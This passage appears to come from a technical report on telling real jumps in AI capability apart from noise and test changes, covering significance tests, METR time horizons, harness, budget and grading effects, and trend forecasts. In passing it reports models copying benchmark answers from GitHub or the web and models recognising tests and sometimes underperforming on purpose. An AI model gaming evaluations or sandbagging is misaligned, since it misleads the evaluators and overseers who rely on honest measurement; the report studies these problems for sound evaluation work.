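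That last detection, of a 0.3-point drop, does not meet a threshold adjusted for the number of tests run. The model flipped on roughly 850 questions, about 450 of them losses, which gives a probability of 0.025. Kübler and colleagues also ran two other tests, one for the worst single benchmark and one that combines the benchmarks' separate results, and they raised the alarm if any of the three probabilities fell below 0.05. Running three tests makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold for each should be stricter, at about 0.017. A drop of 0.6 points on the same model meets that threshold easily, with a probability near 0.00001. The two extra tests also flagged another model whose overall score had fallen by only 0.1 points, although the pooled test did not.

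### Churn behind a small gain

Flips in both directions are called churn. In *Beyond the Mean*, a preregistered study, Cacioli (2026) measured churn between successive versions of two small models, Llama and Qwen. Each version answered 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics ten times. Llama gained 1.6 points between versions and Qwen gained 2.8. Cacioli counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by more than 1.96 estimated standard errors, a rule borrowed from research on psychotherapy patients. By this rule, 28% of questions changed for Qwen, with 306 improving and 254 getting worse. For Llama, the paper's headline figure is 21%, but its separate counts of gains and losses add up to 30%.

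The rule too easily counts questions of medium difficulty as changed. It uses one standard error for all questions, and for Llama a difference of two correct answers in ten is enough to count. If both versions have a true success rate of 50% on a question, they will differ by at least that much about half the time. Noise cannot explain most of the Qwen result, though, because the number of correct answers on the typical changed question moved by nine out of ten. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels at random and found that Qwen had no more losses than in the shuffled data. But swapping the labels on a question turns a loss into a gain, and the question still counts as changed, so this check tests the balance between gains and losses more than their total.

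The changes also differed by subject. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law, although their overall scores rose. A benchmark with more physics questions could therefore have shown Llama getting worse overall. The models in both pairs had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A large and statistically significant change in score may not reflect a change in ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version was correct 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

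All 500 numbers in the test were prime. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that such a test cannot distinguish the ability to recognise primes from a tendency to answer "yes". The post reported a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. It argued that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability had not.

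Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when the model answered "composite" about 98.7% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on such a test, so the June result gives almost no information about ability. The March result is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about two thirds of composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called a number composite only if it had one of those endings would also score about 84%. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors, which explains why the March model did so much worse on their composites.

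Chen and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the drop. They had asked the model to reason step by step, but the June version had stopped doing so, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%. Much of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to one instruction. A test with equal numbers of each correct answer, scored separately for each, would have immediately revealed the model's habit of favoring one answer.

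### Error in indices and time horizons

An index or a time horizon has no simple formula for its error, so analysts often use a bootstrap. They randomly sample the original data, allowing repeats, to make a new data set, then refit the statistical model. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the results estimates the error. Suppose five benchmarks, taken separately, give estimates of 148, 150, 151, 153 and 163 for a model's capability, for an average of 153. About a third of the random draws leave out the 163, while others include it two or three times. The middle 90% of the averages run from about 150 to 157, and that width shows how much the result depends on one benchmark.

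Epoch AI refits capabilities about 10,000 times in this way for its single-subject indices, according to its page *Domain-specific ECI*. For the main ECI, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the published 90% interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

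METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions describes a bootstrap with three levels. The suite's 230 or so tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits a new curve each time. Drawing whole families has the same purpose as Miller's clustered error. The resulting intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, *How to game the METR plot* quotes a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. More attempts per task would narrow this only slightly, because models always pass or always fail many of the tasks.

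METR draws these samples separately for each model, so the published intervals don't account for the models being tested on the same tasks. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap heavily, but this doesn't show that the two models are equal. To test the difference, an analyst should use the same random draw of families and tasks for both models, calculate the ratio of their horizons, and repeat with new draws. The same method applies when comparing two models on an index.

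### METR's modelling choices

The bootstrap accounts for the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite. According to METR's note, this is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The bootstrap does not account for choices that the analyst makes once and applies to every draw. The note estimates the effects of several of these choices.

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
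|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | down by up to 20% for recent models | generally up |
| Using another reasonable curve | down by up to 35% for recent models | up by up to 100% |
| Using only unpublished tasks | within 10% for most models, down 40% for Opus 4.6 | down for many recent models |
| Allowing for errors in human times | down by about 30% for frontier models (anything from 0 to 60%) | up by about 20% (0 to 50%) |
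| Capping human times at 8 hours | down by 10–15% for recent models | little change |
| Dropping the shortest tasks | under 10% | under 10% |

The mistake was a penalty in the fitting program that made every curve too shallow. It shortened the estimated horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was. METR corrected it on 3 March 2026.

Human completion times are uncertain because few people attempt each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method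 is rough, and the note gives its results little weight.

The alternatives mostly leave horizons inside the published intervals, which is reassuring about any single estimate, but several of them affect the newest models most, so they are a bigger concern when looking for a jump. In the clearest case, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes on unpublished tasks alone, almost entirely because of a few public research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the difference reflects how much a handful of tasks can matter. If Opus 4.5 stays near 5 hours, leaving out the public tasks shrinks the step between the two models from 1.3 doublings to about half a doubling.

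## Separating a change in the model from a change in the test

Leaving a few public tasks out of METR's suite more than halved the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed. An evaluator who revises a test between two releases can cause a similar shift by accident. The old model's published score then comes from one test set-up (the tasks, prompts, tools, budget, hardware and grading around the model) and the new model's score comes from another, so

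apparent gain = gain from the model + shift from the set-up.

Suppose the old model scored 60% on last year's test and would score 65% on this year's revised version, where the new model scores 70%. The published scores differ by 10 points, but 5 of those points come from the revision.

| What changes | Usual effect on the apparent gain | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Repairing faulty tasks inflates it, adding harder ones shrinks it | Old models' scores move when rerun |
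| Prompts and tools | Better agent software inflates it | One model scores differently under two sets of software |
| Token budget and effort level | Raising them inflates it, keeping them low can hide it | Scores are still climbing at the limit |
| Hardware | More memory or a faster processor inflates it | Crashes and timeouts, or times that vary by machine |
| Grading | Accepting answers wrongly marked as failures inflates it, closing loopholes shrinks it | Grades disagree with a careful reading of the transcripts |
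| Ceiling correction | Correcting only the new score inflates it | The raw percentages moved much less |
| Training-data contamination | Usually inflates it, because newer models have newer training data | The new model loses more than the old one on fresh questions |
| Models that recognise a test | Either direction | Behaviour changes when the evaluator disguises the test |

### Tasks, agent software and hardware

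*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Comparing agents on the same version is therefore fairly safe, but if a new model is tested on the repaired version and an older one on the original, up to 12 points of the apparent gain could come from the repairs.

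*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a popular coding benchmark. In one task, the instructions led two agents to report the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". As agents improve, faulty tasks account for more of their remaining failures, so repairs can raise the strongest models' scores most.

The software around the model, called the harness, can matter even more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a score means little unless the evaluator names the harness.

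When evaluators replaced SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for programming, with a general-purpose one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 percentage points.

Effects this large are not typical. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates average effects across many benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. But an average can hide large effects on one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings survive a change of scaffold, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Scores range from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web browsing test, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

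Changing the scaffold can affect a result as much as changing the model. In one task from Anthropic's tests of AI research, models had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic reported the best result for each. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a 190× speedup and Mythos Preview reached 399×, about twice as much. But Opus 4.6 had already reached 427× with an experimental scaffold.

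Hardware usually has a smaller effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits and changed nothing else. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the score rose by 6 points. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended level, mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, they let the model install large packages and run heavy tests, so it solved problems it could not solve before. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

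### Token budgets

A token budget limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can process on one task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the frontier time horizon for hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at 80% reliability. An evaluator who raised the budget just as a new model came out could therefore report a sevenfold gain even if the new model were no more capable than the old one.

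Freezing the budget prevents that error but can hide real progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months, or roughly 17-fold growth a year instead of 6-fold. AISI keeps the small budget so that its results stay comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI also says that without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

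The effect of a larger budget depends on the benchmark and the starting budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models at their benchmarks' usual budgets and at much larger ones. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though from only 12 problems, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They rose by 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens. Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores, by 6 to 17 points depending on the benchmark. The paper recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which avoids both errors.

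### Corrected grades and copied answers

While testing Mythos Preview on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. The scores in the first row below come from the original system cards for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet 4.6 card also gives Opus 4.6's score. The reference page *Cybench* lists the corrected scores.

| | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
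|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 82% | 90% | 93% | not yet tested |
| After the correction | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Mythos Preview scored 7 points above Opus 4.6's first published score of 93%, but the same as its corrected score of 100%. A real difference between the models could be hidden because neither could score any higher. Anthropic had also cut the test from 37 puzzles to 35. This could have raised Opus 4.6's score from 93% to 98% at most, even if it had always failed the two dropped puzzles. If Anthropic regraded the same attempts, at least part of the rise to 100% must therefore have come from the grading.

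Graders also make the opposite mistake by giving credit for copied answers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its own Cybench transcripts for models that had found solutions online. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for the older o3 and none for the other models. The numbers are small, but they suggest how a loophole can favour newer models, which are better at finding it. Dan and colleagues describe a much larger case on the original SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

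### Ceilings, contamination and test awareness

A ceiling correction can create a jump when an analyst applies it to only one of two scores. In the earlier example, scores on a four-option test rise from 88% to 92%. Converting both scores with a ceiling of 93.5% gives a gain of 1.36. Converting the old score with a ceiling of 100% and the new one with a ceiling of 93.5% gives a gain of 2.14.

Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers were in a model's training data. Blocking internet access during a test can stop a model from looking up answers, but it doesn't prevent contamination. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more likely it is that a new model trained on it. A lower score on unpublished tasks than on public ones suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because a few unusual tasks can also lower the score, as METR suspects happened with Opus 4.6.

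A model that recognises a test might try harder or behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of such awareness, which the model does not always put into words. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had not yet seen them do so unprompted. Nobody has measured how much test awareness shifts capability scores from one model to the next, so analysts cannot calculate a correction for it.

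### Anthropic's training-speed task

The same system card describes a hardware error that changed the apparent size of two jumps. The error affected a task in which a model rewrites the code that trains a small language model. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves with code that passes all correctness tests. Training time depends on the processor, but Anthropic had not specified one, so each run could use any of several types. In June 2026 it chose one type and reran its recent models on it, with about 30 attempts each.

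| Model | Published | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× | +32% |
| Opus 4.1 | 2.84× | 3.34× | +18% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× | +19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
| Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× | |
| Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× | |

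Mythos 5's score of 69.61× is 64% above Mythos Preview's published score of 42.42×, but 14% above its rerun score of 60.81×. The error therefore exaggerated the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. It also hid part of the previous gain, since Mythos Preview was 41% above Opus 4.6 in the published scores and 98% above it in the reruns.

Even the 14% is uncertain, because the card gives no standard errors for these averages. If we assume that single attempts typically vary by 30%, the difference would be less than two standard errors. Some published scores are also misprinted or inconsistent. The Sonnet 4.6 card printed Opus 4.5's score of 16.53× instead of 22.33×. An April copy of the Mythos Preview card prints 51.91×, but the June card lists the published value as 42.42×. Using 51.91× would make Mythos 5's gain 34%.

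Even with the processor held constant, the task did not measure skill alone. Opus 4.8 scored far below Opus 4.7, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The transcripts show that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements.

### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

When METR replaced Time Horizon 1 with Time Horizon 1.1, it changed both the tasks and the evaluation software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 to 228. It also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available, would have needed major software changes or had been far from the frontier.

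To separate the two changes, METR ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. These are the horizons for OpenAI's o3:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Switching the evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. METR concluded that most of the revisions came from the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share from the software.

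The revisions made the trend steeper because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the growth rate from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold. The models had not changed, so the revisions are not evidence that AI progress sped up.

METR notes that the new estimates mostly fall inside the old confidence intervals. It gives no intervals for the trend since 2024, but for the trend since 2023 the doubling time was 165 days (129 to 211) on the old suite and 131 days (107 to 161) on the new one. The overlap does not show that the two trends are the same. Each interval describes how the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks. An unusual task in both suites pushes both estimates the same way, and much of that error cancels in the difference:

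standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors, about 21 and 14 days, and r is the correlation between the estimates. If r were 0, the standard error of the difference would be 25 days, and the 34-day difference would be 1.4 standard errors. If r were 0.8, the standard error would be 13 days and the difference would be 2.7 standard errors. METR does not report r. An analyst could determine how clear the difference is by using the same random draws of tasks for both trends, as when comparing two models' horizons. Even a clear difference would only show that the suites measure slightly different things, which METR already thinks likely.

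### How to keep scores comparable

1. **Freeze the set-up.** Record the version of every part, and the exact model too, since AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under one name. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers for this purpose. A change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun old models, a change in the second that they must regrade saved answers, and a change in the third that they can reuse old scores.
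2. **Do bridge runs.** A bridge run is a rerun of an older model on the new set-up. Include the previous frontier model and several weaker ones, because the shift can differ between models. If several parts of the set-up changed, test the combinations separately, as METR did.
3. **Link through shared questions.** Compare models on the questions that stayed the same, or use them to anchor an item response scale. METR's two suites have about 100 tasks in common that it did not update at all.
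4. **Subtract the old model's change.** For ratios, use logarithms. On the training-speed task, the apparent gain is ln(69.61/42.42) = 0.495 and Mythos Preview's own shift is ln(60.81/42.42) = 0.360. The remainder, 0.135, is the 14% gain. If possible, run the new model on the old set-up as well. If it benefits more from the change than the old model does, as newer models do with larger token budgets, the size of the gain depends on the set-up and no single number describes it.
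5. **Use fresh questions against contamination.** Give them to both models, because they may simply be harder. If the old model drops from 60% to 55% and the new one from 75% to 60%, difficulty could explain 5 points of the new model's drop, and the other 10 need an explanation.
6. **Report both versions.** Publish old and new scores side by side, so that readers can see how much of a jump depends on the revision.

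### When an old model can no longer run

Developers withdraw old models, so evaluators should do bridge runs before the withdrawal date. METR tested one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks, using the old software, before those models became unavailable. If only the grading has changed, evaluators can regrade saved answers without the model. They can also run the new model on the old set-up, provided the old test is not saturated.

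METR also combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models, and the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. This supports the trend over several years, but it is weak evidence about the latest step, where a small shift matters much more.

Using other models' score changes to correct a model's score is a last resort. Suppose Anthropic had been unable to rerun Mythos Preview on the training-speed task. Scores for the seven other models tested under both set-ups rose by an average of 23% (averaging the logarithms). Applying that average would have put Mythos Preview at about 52× and Mythos 5's gain at 33%, more than twice the true figure. Using the smallest and largest of the seven shifts gives gains of 65% and 3%, and an analyst should report that whole range. If nothing has been measured under both the old and new set-ups, an analyst cannot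 separate a jump on the date of the change from the effect of the change itself. The same is true of misuse counts when a company changes its detection methods on the day it releases a model. In either case, the analyst should start a new series and leave the size of the jump unknown.

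## Forecasting the score expected without the event

Once the old and new models have scores from the same test set-up, an analyst still has to estimate the score expected without the event. That estimate depends on which earlier models the analyst includes, which years they cover and which variable goes on the horizontal axis.

### Which models and which years

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5 on the public ECI. Straight lines through three sets of earlier scores give very different forecasts for that date. All three sets come from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

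| Models in the baseline | Forecast | Fable 5's lead | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frontier models from all developers, September 2024 to April 2026 | 161.8 | 0.7 | under 1 |
| 8 successive best models from Anthropic, February 2025 to May 2026 | 158.0 | 4.5 | about 4 |
| 10 frontier models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 143.7 | 18.8 | about 35 |

The all-developer line tests whether the best available AI improved faster than expected, and Fable 5 barely exceeded it. The Anthropic line tests whether Anthropic sped up. Its models had been trailing the frontier (Opus 4.8 was almost 4 points below the all-developer line in late May), so a large part of Fable 5's improvement over them was catching up. The last line shows how far AI has come since developers began to release reasoning models, and every recent model looks like an enormous jump against it.

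People had already argued over the first two baselines in April. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale and found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for all developers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the conversion meant much. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz thought Claude models should be compared only with each other. That is the right baseline for judging whether Anthropic's research has sped up, but someone defending a network against the best available model needs the trend for all developers.

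Frontier-only series are biased because noise that raises a model's score also makes the model more likely to enter the series. A model can even enter on a tiny gain, as GPT-5 Pro did by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore repeats its analysis on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on daily series of the best score available, which prevent a burst of releases from getting extra weight. Its broad conclusions stayed the same. However, ninety days without a new model add ninety points to a daily series without adding information, so the usual formulas would give an interval that is far too narrow.

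The fitted period should end before the event, because including the new model's score moves the line towards that score. Suppose nine models came out at quarterly intervals, and the ninth scores 6 points above the line fitted to the first eight. Including the ninth in the fit raises the line by 2.3 points at that date and shrinks the gap to 3.7. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 avoids this by ending the fitted period before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fall on the resulting line, and Opus 5 is above it.

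### Date, training compute or general ability

A plot of scores against release date combines the effects of everything that improves over time, including larger training runs, better methods and better data. If the analyst instead plots scores against training compute (the number of calculations used to train the model), a gain from a larger training run no longer counts as a departure from the trend.

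Ho and colleagues model capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where b rises as training methods improve. They estimate an average k of about 0.17 from three families of Llama models. Training a model with five times the compute expected for its date would then add 0.17 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. Frontier models gain about 0.55 units a year, so this model would be six months ahead of the trend over time, even though its capability is exactly what its compute predicts. Using each family's own k instead of the average gives a lead of four to seven months, and frontier models may respond to compute differently from Llama.

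Both descriptions of such a model are correct, because defenders face its abilities six months early and researchers don't need a new training method to explain them. The lead lasts only if the developer keeps its compute above the old trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that extra compute explains that model's lead, but its author could not find reliable compute figures for recent models. Most developers of frontier models no longer publish these figures, so outsiders can rarely use compute as the baseline.

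An analyst can also forecast a score from a model's general ability, to check whether the model is unusually good at one skill for its overall strength. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several measures predict scores on six benchmarks, using 38 models. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points for predictions from release date and 10.2 for predictions from compute. It fell to 8.0 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two answers, and to 6.8 with a single score that summarised the other benchmarks.

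Forecasters don't know a future model's general ability, so they have to forecast that too. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line from date to ability, then an S-shaped curve from ability to the benchmark score. For frontier models, this two-step method had a typical error of 8.2 points when ability was measured by the summary score and 9.5 when it was measured by the Chatbot Arena rating, compared with 12.5 for forecasting the benchmark score directly from the date. They had few frontier models to test on, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. General ability can't serve as the baseline for detecting a general jump, because a model that suddenly improved at everything would still score what its ability predicts.

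### The prediction interval

A forecast needs a prediction interval, the range in which one new score should fall if the old trend still holds. For a straight line, it extends this far on each side of the forecast:

half-width = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the residual spread (the typical distance of earlier scores from the line), n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's date, xᵢ are the earlier dates and x̄ is their average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and is larger when n is small. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope.

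In an illustrative case, eight models came out at quarterly intervals, their scores rose by 14 points a year, and the residual spread was 1.5 points.

1. Number the earlier quarters 0 to 7. Their average is 3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 42.
2. The new model arrives in quarter 8, which is 4.5 quarters from the average. The last term is 4.5²/42 = 0.48.
3. The square root of 1 + 0.125 + 0.48 is 1.27. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a standard error of 1.9 points.
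4. With six degrees of freedom, t is 2.45 for a 95% interval, so the interval is ±4.7 points.

At 14 points a year, 4.7 points is four months of progress. A model three months ahead would usually fall inside the interval and look like ordinary scatter.

The interval widens if the new score is less certain than the older ones. For example, a further standard error of 1.7 points raises the combined error to √(1.9² + 1.7²) = 2.55 points and widens the interval to ±6.2 points, or over five months. Only the extra uncertainty is added, because s already includes the noise in the older scores. Extra uncertainty is common for the strongest models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, implies a standard error of about 2 points.

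More history helps, as the same illustrative slope and spread show when the new score carries no extra error:

| Earlier models | Interval one quarter ahead | Interval one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±10.2 points | ±17.4 points |
| 8 | ±4.7 points | ±5.8 points |
| 16 | ±3.6 points | ±3.9 points |

The formula assumes that the models scatter independently around the line, but one badly estimated benchmark can shift many models' index scores at once. To account for this, Epoch AI uses a bootstrap, which refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, pools the 500 forecasts, each with its own scatter, and takes the middle 90%. For 9 June 2026, this gives an interval from 158.9 to 166.9 around a trend value of 162.0.

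### Months ahead of trend

Points on an index mean little to most readers, so analysts often convert a gap into time:

months ahead = (score − forecast)/monthly rate of progress

If scores rise 14 points a year, or 1.17 points a month, a 6-point gap equals 5.1 months of progress. Gaps in time horizon are measured in doublings, so a model with twice the forecast horizon is one doubling time ahead.

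Converting the gap from points to months makes the errors lopsided, because the slope affects both the size of the gap and the number of points each month is worth. In the illustrative series, the data are compatible with slopes between about 12 and 16 points a year. If the true slope is 12, the forecast drops, the gap grows from 6 points to 8.25, and each month is worth only 1 point, so the model is 8.3 months ahead. If the slope is 16, the model is 2.8 months ahead, which is closer to the best estimate of 5.1 months.

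Epoch AI found a similar imbalance on its index of hacking benchmarks. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The result also depends on the date the analyst assigns to the model. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months, using the release date instead of the completion date makes the model's lead over the forecast appear two months shorter.

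### Other developers as a comparison

Confounders can bias any forecast based only on a developer's own past scores. Comparison series can help if the same confounders affected them but the event did not.

The simplest method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's gain from the gain of the developer under study. Between 5 March and 9 June 2026, Anthropic's best public ECI score rose 7.5 points, from 155.0 to 162.5, and OpenAI's rose 3.2. The estimated effect of whatever Anthropic did differently is therefore 4.3 points. This assumes that both companies would have gained the same amount without the event. Google's best score didn't change during those months, so using Google as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 7.5 points.

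Synthetic control replaces this arbitrary choice with a weighted average of several developers' scores, using the weights that best reproduce the studied developer's scores before the event. If those weights were 60% OpenAI and 40% Google, the average would have risen by 1.9 points and the estimated effect would be 5.6 points. The weights normally cannot be negative and must add up to 100%, so the method fails for a developer that already scored higher than all the others, because no average of lower scores can match it.

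Bayesian structural time series, which Brodersen and colleagues described in 2015, forecasts a series from its own past and from comparison series, allowing its level and slope to drift over time. The model simulates many ways the series could have continued without the event, and the differences between the real scores and these simulations give a range for the event's effect. The method works best with many regular observations, such as weekly counts of misuse. A developer that releases four models a year produces so few observations that the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

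All three methods need a comparison that the event did not affect. Other AI developers rarely provide one, because developers hire each other's staff, read the same research, buy similar chips and time their releases to compete. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own. If rivals copy an advance, the comparison series rises too and the estimated effect shrinks. For example, difference-in-differences would give an effect of zero if every developer gained 10 points from the same advance.

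Other developers' models are most useful as a baseline during the few months before those developers can copy an advance, and for questions about one company. An analyst can also compare skills within a single model, for example by using image tasks as the baseline for a training method aimed at code, although better training in one area often helps in others. To judge whether the whole frontier has sped up, an analyst can only compare it with its own past progress.

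### Replaying forecasts and registering them

A walk-forward check shows how well a forecasting method would have worked. The analyst uses only the data available at an earlier date to forecast the next model's score, then compares the forecast with the real score. Repeating this for each later model shows how often ordinary releases would have looked like jumps. Epoch AI used a version of this check to choose between eight types of curve, judging them mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Anthropic ran a walk-forward check for Mythos Preview, recalculating the AECI at each past release date, but the model's system card gives no error figures.

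The 13 frontier models in Epoch AI's reasoning-era data allow a small check of the straight-line forecast. A line fitted to the first five scores predicts the sixth, a line fitted to the first six predicts the seventh, and so on up to Fable 5. The eight predictions have a typical error of 1.4 points, or just over one month of progress. Seven of the eight scores fall inside their 90% prediction intervals, about as many as expected. The exception, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 2.3 points above its forecast, barely outside the interval.

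This check is easier than real forecasting in two ways. It uses the scores as they stood in September 2026, after newer models and benchmarks had slightly changed them. It also starts the series at the first reasoning models, which a forecaster at the time might not have known to do. A line fitted to the five frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the latest in August 2024, would have predicted a score of about 131 for August 2025, with a 90% interval from 126 to 137. GPT-5 scored 150. Ho and colleagues replayed a forecast from September 2024 on their own data and described it as only slightly too low, even though they had deliberately picked the worst possible starting date, just as reasoning models arrived.

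The interval thus describes ordinary scatter around a continuing trend and doesn't predict whether the trend will change. It is suited to detecting a jump because a score far outside it is evidence that the old trend no longer holds. Analysts need other methods when they don't know the date of the change.

A replay still lets the analyst try several baselines and keep the most convenient one. Registering the forecast before the release prevents this if the analyst publishes the list of models, the period, the axis and the interval along with the central number. Otherwise the analyst could wait for Fable 5's score and then choose whether to report a lead of three weeks, four months or three years. Epoch AI's trend page comes close to a registered forecast, with values and intervals for every week until January 2027.

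### How recent forecasts performed

Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 can be compared with the results. Pimpale and colleagues made one in February 2025, using their two-step method with Chatbot Arena ratings. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected the other from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecasts of these 421 people and the outcomes.

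| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began, including o3 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 73% |
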